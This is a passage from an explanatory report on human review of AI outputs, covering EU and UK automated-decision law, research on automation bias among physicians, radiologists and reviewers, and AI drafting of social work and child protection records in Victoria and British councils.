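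By contrast, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A tool for judging benefit claims is therefore high-risk even if a reviewer can overturn every output.

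A reviewer's role can be evidence that a system does only narrow or preparatory work and so qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). But a developer cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring human review. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would also refuse it to components whose outputs materially influence the examination of an individual case, such as an application for essential public benefits. A system that summarises claims would probably be refused for that reason if caseworkers read the summary instead of the claim. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

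The AI Act requires human oversight, among other duties, once a system is high-risk, whereas under data protection law human involvement releases an organisation from the special duties that apply to solely automated decisions.

### Two hundred approvals a day

Suppose an officer in a British benefits office approves 200 AI recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day and changes none. If she takes no breaks, she has an average of two minutes and fifteen seconds for each.

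She may still be reviewing the recommendations even if she changes none in a day. Suppose that 2% of them are wrong and that she catches half of those. She would change two a day on average, but if the errors fall at random, she would have about a 13% chance of changing none on a given day. Over a week of 1,000 recommendations, that chance drops to about 1 in 23,000. A single day without changes is therefore weak evidence, but if she makes none for a month, either the system is almost never wrong or she almost never notices its errors.

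The office cannot tell which from her approvals alone. It could have a colleague decide a sample of the same claims without seeing the recommendations. It could also plant some wrong recommendations and count how many she approves. The ICO's toolkit suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information.

She probably satisfies part of the British draft. She acts before the letter goes out, can change the result, and may have had good training. It is less clear whether she assesses each claim and considers the data behind it. Two minutes might be enough for a claimant with one job and one payslip, but it is not enough for someone with three part-time jobs and twelve pages of medical evidence. Nobody could tell from a log of 200 clicks whether she had opened either file.

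| Rules | Has she taken the decisions? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (if the office were in the EU) | Probably not | Unlawful unless legislation authorises it with safeguards, or the claimant explicitly consents |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Probably not, unless records show real assessment | The four safeguards apply; claims with health data must also meet a condition in Article 22B |
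| California's rules | Probably not, on the definition | Nothing, because public benefits are outside the rules |
| EU AI Act, on the Commission's draft (if the office were in the EU) | Makes no difference | The system is high-risk either way |

The entry for Article 22 extends SCHUFA slightly. That case concerned a score that one company passed to another, while here the system and the officer belong to the same office. But the CJEU found it enough that the score settled "almost all" refusals, and this officer follows the system every time.

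Because the British test applies to each decision separately, she could take some decisions herself and leave others to the machine. Suppose that 180 of the recommendations are to pay and 20 are to refuse. If she spends half a minute on each payment, she has 18 minutes for each refusal. Probably only the refusals would then count as human decisions. The safeguards would still cover the payments, since an award of benefit has a legal effect even when it is welcome, and this would help a claimant whom the system has awarded too little.

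### Does the line reward token reviewers?

An office that openly lets software decide must tell claimants so, hear their side and offer them a human reviewer. If it pays someone to click "approve" on the software's decisions, it can claim that a human decided and that these duties don't apply. The click doesn't help claimants, and the office can use it to deflect their complaints. The National Law Review describes California's rule as a "human involvement" exception that lets organisations avoid burdensome compliance work.

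The regulators reply that a token review does not count as a human decision, so the safeguards still apply and an organisation that omits them is breaking the law. The ICO has already applied this reasoning to recruitment. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers, many of which described their tools as decision support. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO found there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, and that the tools were making significant decisions about candidates.

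That is a good answer in law, but each organisation classifies its own decisions, and a wrong classification tends to go unnoticed. An employer that believes its software only supports decisions will not tell candidates that software rejected them, so they have no reason to complain.

Official figures have the same problem. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that many systems retain some human involvement. The recruitment findings suggest that the label is poor evidence of human involvement. The ICO also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs, but this does not show how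 many errors they catch.

The UK's reform has probably weakened the incentive for organisations to pretend that a human makes the decision. When the law banned most solely automated decisions, an organisation could make a forbidden system look lawful by adding a token reviewer. For decisions based on ordinary data, a token reviewer now only helps the organisation avoid the four safeguards, and providing those may well cost less than paying the reviewer. The old incentive remains for health and other sensitive data, where Article 22B can still make a solely automated decision unlawful.

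Critics want to remove the incentive entirely. In a *Briefing* paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, delli Santi (2025) recommended extending the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions. People's rights would then no longer depend on how carefully an officer checks the software's output. But the rights would cover many more decisions, including some in which the software did very little, and the same overloaded officers might have to handle the resulting requests.

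A narrower version would attach the rights to decisions that an AI output strongly influences, whether or not anyone reviewed the output. Colorado's new law does roughly this for explanations and reconsideration, and the SCHUFA ruling suggests a similar approach. An office can count how often its officers depart from the recommendations, and a regulator can ask to see that count. The count cannot show whether the benefits officer was right to agree 200 times, but it is reason enough to give the claimants an explanation and a way to challenge the result.

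## How well people catch errors in AI outputs

Researchers measure how many errors people miss by planting wrong outputs among correct ones and seeing which ones people accept. Agreement rates alone can't show this, because a benefits officer who agrees with 200 recommendations in a day may be right every time.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, including how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations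 for three of the cases.

Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with the original recommendations averaged 84.9% and those with the altered set averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered set.

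These averages understate the damage because three of the six recommendations in the altered set were still sound. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

However, the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so some of the gap is help that the other physicians missed, not harm from being misled. The trial shows that physicians can still be misled after 20 hours of training, but because all of them had the training, it cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

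### Experience and wrong advice

In the best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

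The mammography study compared wrong AI suggestions with right ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared reading scans with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways, and the AI in some cases marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
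|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false marks clearly misled the inexperienced readers, who had done as well as anyone when working without the AI. They did not mislead the most experienced readers, though each figure for the brain scans is based on only 30 ratings. In the mammography study, even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half of their accuracy, so experience alone does not reliably protect against AI errors.

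### Four steps to a correction

To correct an error, a reviewer has to suspect the output, find evidence independent of it, decide which to trust, and act on that decision. Each step depends on the one before, so modest failure rates compound. A reviewer who succeeds at each step 80% of the time will correct only about 41% of errors.

People usually need a trigger before they suspect an error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code for them. Some of the code was correct, some had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and some had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI recalled that a citation of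 a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". A case note seldom contains such an obvious sign of error, since a false statement like "leaves child with neighbour when drinking" reads as smoothly as the true sentences around it.

People also check AI outputs less when they trust the tools more. Health professionals surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking, on average, about 70% of the text that generative AI drafted for their records. Those who trusted the tools more checked less thoroughly, and those who had seen errors checked more thoroughly. Checking less could be sensible if they skim only the safe passages, and the survey can't rule that out. But it is hard to know which passages are safe if nobody has measured where the tool makes mistakes.

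The second step fails when people look for evidence in the wrong place. Many of the programmers who missed silent defects had run checks, but these were generic and could not have exposed the particular defect. Rereading a draft case note to see whether it makes sense is also a generic check. To catch the lost tense, the social worker would have to replay that part of the recording or recall what the mother said.

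Even good evidence may not be enough for people to catch an error. Some of the programmers had evidence of the defect and misread it. The radiologists in the mammography study could see the image itself, the best evidence available, throughout, and many still followed the suggestion.

Reviewers who doubt an AI output can act on that doubt only if the tool allows it. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, overseers who could select only one action felt less responsible and less knowledgeable than the others. Yet they decided faster and chose better in the first nine rounds, when the AI always left the correct action available. Narrowing six actions to four or two did not significantly improve performance, so the narrowing helped only when it left overseers no real choice. A deployer that judges a tool by its average results might well remove the reviewer's choice for that reason, and the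 harm would show only when the AI was wrong.

### Why omissions are harder to find

Suppose the council's tool gets the tense right but leaves out the end of what the mother said, and writes "Mother used to leave child with neighbour when drinking." This is true, but it omits her fourteen months without a drink, so a manager could still read the note as a reason to call a meeting.

A reviewer can look for false statements by checking the source of each sentence in the note. To find omissions, he must search the whole visit instead of the ten-line note and decide whether each thing the mother said belonged in it. Links from each sentence to the recording would not point him to something the draft left out.

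A fluent draft also looks complete, and the closest experimental evidence on this comes from lists of diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis with little or no explanation, and others saw a ranked list of five with a short justification for each. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% of the time if its explanation was sound and 80% if the explanation was unsound. The corresponding rates for radiologists who saw a single diagnosis were 25% and 31%.

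Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, so people stop looking for a sixth. This is plausible, but GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases when it wrote lists and gave a wrong diagnosis in five cases when it wrote single answers, so the two groups did not see exactly the same errors.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports a similar failure with images. Participants searched for target letters while a mock AI model drew boxes around its guesses. Those who overestimated the model's accuracy were much worse at finding targets it had left unmarked, because they did not search the rest of the image thoroughly. Someone who trusts an AI summary may likewise see no reason to check the original file.

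### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and it is a concern for people reviewing the outputs of good AI systems, because those outputs contain few errors.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

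The students knew the proportions, so part of this was reasonable. If only one cell in ten is cancerous, a doubtful cell is probably healthy, and calling it healthy reduces the total number of mistakes. But it also means missing more cancers, which is worse overall when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. If each of three people independently has a probability *p* of being right about an image, the probability that a majority is right is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At the students' 48.9% success rate on cancerous cells, a majority of three would be right only 48.4% of the time. Epping and colleagues also found this pattern when they pooled real answers. When one image in ten showed cancer, majority votes among seven people missed more cancers than individuals did.

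A different voting rule would help more. If any one of three independent reviewers could send an image for a closer look, all three would miss a cancerous cell only about 13% of the time. The real miss rate would be higher, though, because reviewers who share a bias are not independent. This rule would also produce many more false alarms.

The letter-search experiment suggests that something similar happens when people check an AI model's work. As the mock model became more accurate, participants worked faster and got more answers right overall, but they became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. So fewer errors may remain after review when a model is more accurate, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the model's mistakes.

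*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that, in research on diagnostic automation, people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. A reviewer can miss most of a reliable tool's rare errors and also overrule too many of its correct outputs.

### What current models get wrong

The best current models still make errors on easy questions, though rarely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

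Part of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only about 89% of the time. A deployer deciding whether to let a tool do a routine task unsupervised still needs the figure for consistent success.

The questions are not a fair sample of office work. The error rate in a benefits office might be lower than 2% to 4%, because Kelly and colleagues built the questions from seed questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in earlier trials, or higher, because real claims can be long, messy and ambiguous. If 3% of outputs are wrong, an officer who handles 200 a day would receive about six wrong ones. Errors would then be much rarer than the cancerous cells that students missed half the time.

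The results show that models sometimes fail on questions that look easy, so a reviewer who focuses on difficult cases will miss some errors. Seventy-three percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which suggests taking extra care with anything a tool has read from a photograph or scanned form. A short trial can mislead a buyer. If 3% of outputs are wrong, a council that checks 20 has about a 54% chance of finding no errors.

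In the same results, the five best models succeeded at least once in four tries on every group of related questions, so many of their errors did not appear on every try. Software could catch some of these errors before a person sees the output by submitting the same question several times and flagging answers that differ. It would not catch an error that the model repeats every time.

### When a person improves on the AI

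Reviewers also change outputs that were right. If a tool gets 97 of every 100 outputs right, a reviewer who fixes half of the errors but spoils two correct outputs per 100 lowers accuracy from 97% to 96.5%. To know whether review helps, researchers have to compare the person and the AI working together against each working alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, much like the approval arrangements in laws and usage policies.

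People working with the AI did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was more accurate.

Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis describes, illustrate the difference. At identifying birds in photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. The people reading hotel reviews were close to guessing, so they had little basis for overruling it.

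Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

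Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because dividing the work lets each do what it is good at instead of having one check the other's finished work. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The effects also varied so widely between experiments that the average effect is a poor guide to any particular office or hospital.

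Accuracy is not enough if the person and the model make the same mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions under which a person and a model together outperform either alone, and finds that these conditions depend heavily on how correlated their errors are. Current models did not naturally meet the conditions on a range of real-world forecasting tests, and prompting them to make different mistakes from people had little effect.

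A reviewer therefore adds most when he has information that the AI lacks, as the social worker did after being in the room. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had the same images and case descriptions as GPT-4, and the model alone outperformed every group of them, including those who had its advice.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Developers often offer explanations to help reviewers, but the evidence on whether they help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

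Feedback seems to matter. When people had both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the uncertainty range includes zero. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination fell short by 0.31. None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so other differences between them could explain these results. Still, people plausibly need to learn which explanations came with wrong answers before they can use explanations well.

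The form of an AI explanation also affects how well people catch errors. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw the steps followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, far less often than those who saw lists.

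That is good evidence against lists, but weaker evidence that reasoning helps people catch errors, because radiologists shown only a diagnosis resisted wrong advice about as well as those shown the reasoning. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists' gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it disappeared in the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though those cases leave out some in which the format could have mattered most. A model's stated reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

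Confidence signals look more promising when they come from a source other than the model being checked. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The light was based on ratings from three models from different families. According to the abstract, the physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

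This is one of the few remedies tested in a randomised trial on professionals who were given wrong advice. The light helps with the first step by showing the physician which case to suspect. Unlike a model's own confidence score, it also draws on evidence from outside the model under review. The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which of them worked. If all three rating models share the original model's mistake, a green light will make the physician less careful than no light would.

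Another remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about research on how people use AI advice, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect was especially strong when physicians saw an explanation first.

People who form their own view before seeing an AI's output may resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy if they saw its suggestions before forming a hypothesis, but did little if they saw them afterwards. If the reviewer's job is to catch errors, the benefit of an independent first view probably outweighs this drawback. The method also takes longer, and a social worker who writes his own note before reading the AI's draft has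 saved no time. An office might reasonably keep this method for refusals, serious allegations and a random sample of everything else.

Warnings are much cheaper, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they made people less likely to absorb an AI system's bias. It found no evidence that it mattered whether the system raised false alarms or missed cases. The participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, but professionals who see the same warning on every screen may well stop noticing it. The physicians in Pakistan did badly when given wrong advice, even though they had far more preparation than a warning.

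Practice with feedback may help more, particularly against the prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The labellers also saw images with known answers and got feedback on those. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer of them in the images that needed labels. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

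A benefits office that tests its officers with planted wrong recommendations could copy this by telling them straight away which ones they missed. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including omissions, and somebody would have to remove them before they reached a claimant. In ordinary work, feedback is slow or never comes. The social worker who approved the false sentence heard nothing for a month, and he might never have learned that the draft was wrong if the manager had not called a meeting.

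## Families: child protection and social work records

In about September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The court had already removed a young child from parents who faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child, and the report would help it decide on longer-term arrangements. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), later investigated.

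According to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, the worker's court report stated that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes. The report also listed the same doll among the family's strengths, as evidence that the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report, and the department submitted it to the court.

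About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read the report and noticed strange language and a weak risk assessment. The lawyer suspected that ChatGPT had been used and alerted the child protection office. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child, but that they made the danger seem smaller and could have led to too little protection.

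This error was easier to find than the lost tense in the council's case note, because the report contradicted itself and nobody needed a recording or a memory of the visit to notice. The worker told the department that they had checked ChatGPT's text and edited it to make sense, but OVIC doubted this because of what the worker had left in. The manager also missed the error. Managers who assume that a trained colleague wrote the analysis have little reason to look for this kind of mistake, because someone with that training would not make it.

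The writing style helped alert the lawyer. The department's list of warning signs included American spelling, overly positive descriptions and needlessly sophisticated wording. These were typical of ChatGPT in 2023, and a current model given a few of the department's own reports would probably show far fewer of them.

### A hundred more suspected cases

The department reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled in a year. In 100 of them, about one in eight, it found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT to write court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments. The senior staff who did the review often couldn't tell ChatGPT's influence from the unit's generally poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed about the same document, so the true number could be higher or lower.

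They thought that none of these documents distorted the risk to a child as badly as the first report had, and OVIC agreed after reading nine examples. One of the nine describes a filthy family home with "overflowing trash cans" and mildew on the bathroom walls. A reader can't tell from the text whether the worker saw the mildew or ChatGPT invented it. If ChatGPT invented it, the file contains a false allegation about the family.

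The department could not look up what staff had typed into ChatGPT, because its logs recorded only who had opened the website. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had opened it in the second half of 2023. When the chief information officer emailed them to ask what they used it for, ten replied. The worker's team had known about the practice for three or four months, and the worker had shown colleagues how to do it.

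### Why the regulator found the department at fault

Victorian privacy law requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. The department argued that it had done so. It had a code of conduct, online privacy courses and an acceptable-use policy, and the worker had broken several provisions of that policy. The department had also briefed managers on the risks of generative AI in May 2023.

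Rachel Dixon, the deputy commissioner who made the findings, held that these measures were not enough. The department had no rules on when staff could use such tools, had not trained ordinary staff in them and had not blocked the websites. She said that staff could not be expected to learn how to handle such new tools from general guidance, and that relying on managers to pass on a briefing was not an effective way to reach everyone else.

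Dixon did not clear the worker, who had resigned by then, and rejected the worker's claim to have kept personal information out of ChatGPT. She did not have to divide the blame between the worker and the department, because the law she applied puts the duty on the organisation. Her reasoning is still close to Thompson's standard for executives, since she asked whether the department should have foreseen this kind of mistake. The department accepted that it had broken the law but called the case "an isolated incident".

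OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use these tools, rather than to check their outputs more carefully. The department also had to block ChatGPT, 14 similar services and Microsoft 365 Copilot until 5 November 2026, though it could ask to lift the blocks earlier if it had very strong evidence that its controls had improved. The blocking period has now ended, but that alone does not permit anyone to use the tools, because the notice set no end date for the instruction to staff.

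A ban made sense where nobody had chosen the tool, tested it or told staff what it gets wrong. Many British councils have instead bought tools for the purpose, which removes some of the reasons for a ban.

### What British social workers report

AI transcription tools record a conversation, transcribe it and draft the official note. One of these tools was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). Imogen Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that published a study of these tools in February 2026.

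According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, the Institute carried out 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes all 39 interviewees as social workers. However, Oliver Bruff, one of the Institute's researchers, says in CELCIS's webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that the interviews were mostly with social workers, but also with senior managers and experts from industry and universities.

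Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved only an occasional two or three minutes. One no longer turned her laptop on at weekends. Several said they could pay more attention to a family when they did not have to type.

Social workers also described errors in the drafts. One draft said a client had suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned, and the social worker removed the claim before it reached the file. Others found gibberish, the wrong names, or a passage about somebody's cat in a child's record. One social worker called the language her tool used about children horrific.

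None of the Institute's interviewees said they had missed an error in their own work, but some had seen errors in their colleagues' records. The Institute may have interviewed the careful ones, but it is at least as likely that some interviewees had missed errors too, because people who miss an error usually don't find out.

Social workers varied widely in how they checked the AI drafts. Some read a draft for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time, and Parker reports that some spent hours. A two-minute read can catch an obvious error and perhaps a wrong name, but it is no use for finding what the tool left out of an hour's conversation.

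The interviews can't show how often errors reach the files, and they don't show whether AI drafts are worse than the notes they replace, which a tired social worker may have written from memory. Parker acknowledges that the tools might do as well or better if used responsibly. Councils have no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy or bias, and Bruff says their own evaluations mostly measure time saved.

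That emphasis affects the checking. One manager quoted in the magazine wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. If a tool saves an hour on each note but a careful check takes half an hour, the real saving is half an hour. A council that fills the whole hour with another visit has in effect decided that the checks will be quick. Parker argues that councils should protect the saved time for reviewing. Most of the social workers she describes could still decide how to use that time, although one team leader expected that targets might change this.

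### Whether the social worker should own the note

Councils and developers mostly agree that staff are responsible for the drafts AI produces. Stephen Morgan, the chief social work officer of Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, said in the CELCIS webinar that staff must edit every note and "must own that". Bruff heard the same principle throughout his interviews with the industry. The British government is building its own tool for council housing services, and MHCLG Digital promises in *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) that an officer will review any AI text before it reaches a case record.

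The social work association's magazine reports the Institute's warning that association members could face "professional or legal repercussions" for the tool's mistakes.

The councils have a good case. The social worker was in the room and is usually the only employee who can say what the parent said. Professional standards already require accurate records. If the person who signs a note is not responsible for it, a family may struggle to find anyone who is.

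Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist in one, and says that his council does not ask it to analyse anything. The comparison works for a transcript but not for a summary, because a tool that summarises, unlike a typist, selects which facts to include and could leave out a mother's fourteen months without a drink.

Some faults in AI summaries are also invisible to a social worker who reads them one at a time, so the developer or the council has to compare many of them. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes a study in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems, compared with men's, when it summarised case notes, though each summary might look reasonable to the social worker who approved it.

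MHCLG Digital accepts part of the job of checking AI outputs. It says it will continuously test its tool's transcripts and summaries, including for bias against particular groups. The tests will be automated, so people will still need to check some of the results against real recordings. But this is a fairer division of work than telling the social worker to take responsibility for whatever the tool produces.

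Dumfries and Galloway does add a second check, in which first-line managers make sure that records are personal to the child and do not look as though AI wrote them. Morgan has a decent reason for this, since adults who grew up in care come back to read their files. But the Victorian report was detected because it looked as though AI wrote it. If managers remove the odd phrasing but miss a false statement, the next reader has less reason to doubt it. A label saying that AI drafted the note would still warn readers after the phrasing is fixed, and the Institute also wants decision-makers to be able to identify such records more easily.

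### When the recording is gone

A social worker can replay a doubtful passage only while the recording exists. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a blog post by Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE, who warns that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. In the example of the council's note, the manager called the child protection meeting after a month. By then the audio might have been deleted, leaving the mother no way to prove that she had said "used to".

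Lefley adds that the language models in these tools help fill gaps where the sound is poor or the recording has long silences. This makes a plausible transcript more likely, but also a fabricated one. If a parent tells a family court "I didn't say that", the judge may have only the note and the memory of the social worker, who may well have reread the note to refresh it. Lefley also expects parents to dispute accurate records because they know no recording can contradict them.

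Family courts managed without recordings when social workers wrote their own notes. Those notes contained errors, but each sentence was some evidence of what the social worker thought they had heard, because they had composed it. When software composes the sentence, the social worker's approval is weaker evidence, especially if they gave it in two minutes.

Keeping every recording also has drawbacks, because the audio captures families in their homes on some of their worst days. Social workers told the Institute that some children dislike being recorded because it reminds them of police interviews. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to work out a standard together. One reasonable compromise would be to show the family the note within a few days and keep the audio until they have had a fair chance to dispute the note.

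### What carers think of a checked note

In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) tested how much a check on AI notes matters to people who use social care. They recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed answers from 1,102. Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home.

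Each carer saw one of three endings, assigned at random. In the first, the social worker typed the notes. In the second, AI summarised a recording and the social worker reviewed the summary, correcting it where necessary. In the third, she used the AI summary without checking it against the recording. The table shows the percentage of carers who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

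| Statement about the process | Social worker's own notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| It was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| It gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| It dealt with Alex as an individual and not merely as a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| It respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

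On six of the nine measures in the study, average ratings for the checked AI summary did not differ significantly from those for the social worker's own notes. The carers preferred her notes for privacy, for treating Alex as a person and for collecting only necessary information. The unchecked summary did significantly worse than the checked one on eight measures.

The experiment measured whether the process seemed fair, not whether the notes were accurate. No carer saw a summary or any error in one. They read that the social worker had reviewed it "to ensure it accurately reflected what was discussed", and had no reason to doubt that she had succeeded. In the unchecked version, they read explicitly that she had not compared the summary with the recording, which may have made the process look worse than if a council had simply not mentioned checking.

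A council could therefore win much of this trust just by announcing that a social worker checks every note. The announcement would be true whether the social worker skimmed the note for two minutes or spent an hour checking it against the recording, but the skim would leave far more errors in the file. Councils that rely on public support for checked notes ought to find out how many errors their checks catch and tell people the results.

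Many carers also wrote comments. Those whom Meers and colleagues call "cautious adopters" often wanted the person being assessed to see the summary and be able to correct it, in addition to a professional's check. The sample was not representative of the public, but about half of the carers looked after someone who had been through a needs assessment, so they had some idea of what might go wrong.

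### How a risk score differs from a draft

Staff seem to trust drafting tools more than tools that make judgements. Meers and colleagues cite 2024 research in which practitioners were unanimously averse to algorithmic decision systems but strongly interested in help with paperwork. The Victorian report shows that the two can overlap, because ChatGPT's drafting changed the assessment of risk. People can recognise a score as a judgement they might disagree with, which is harder to do when the judgement is contained in drafted text.

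The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool searches the county's records on the people involved and produces a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. It therefore predicts what the authorities will do, which is not quite the same as predicting danger to the child. Screeners could depart from the score, but they needed a supervisor's approval to close the highest-scoring cases without an investigation.

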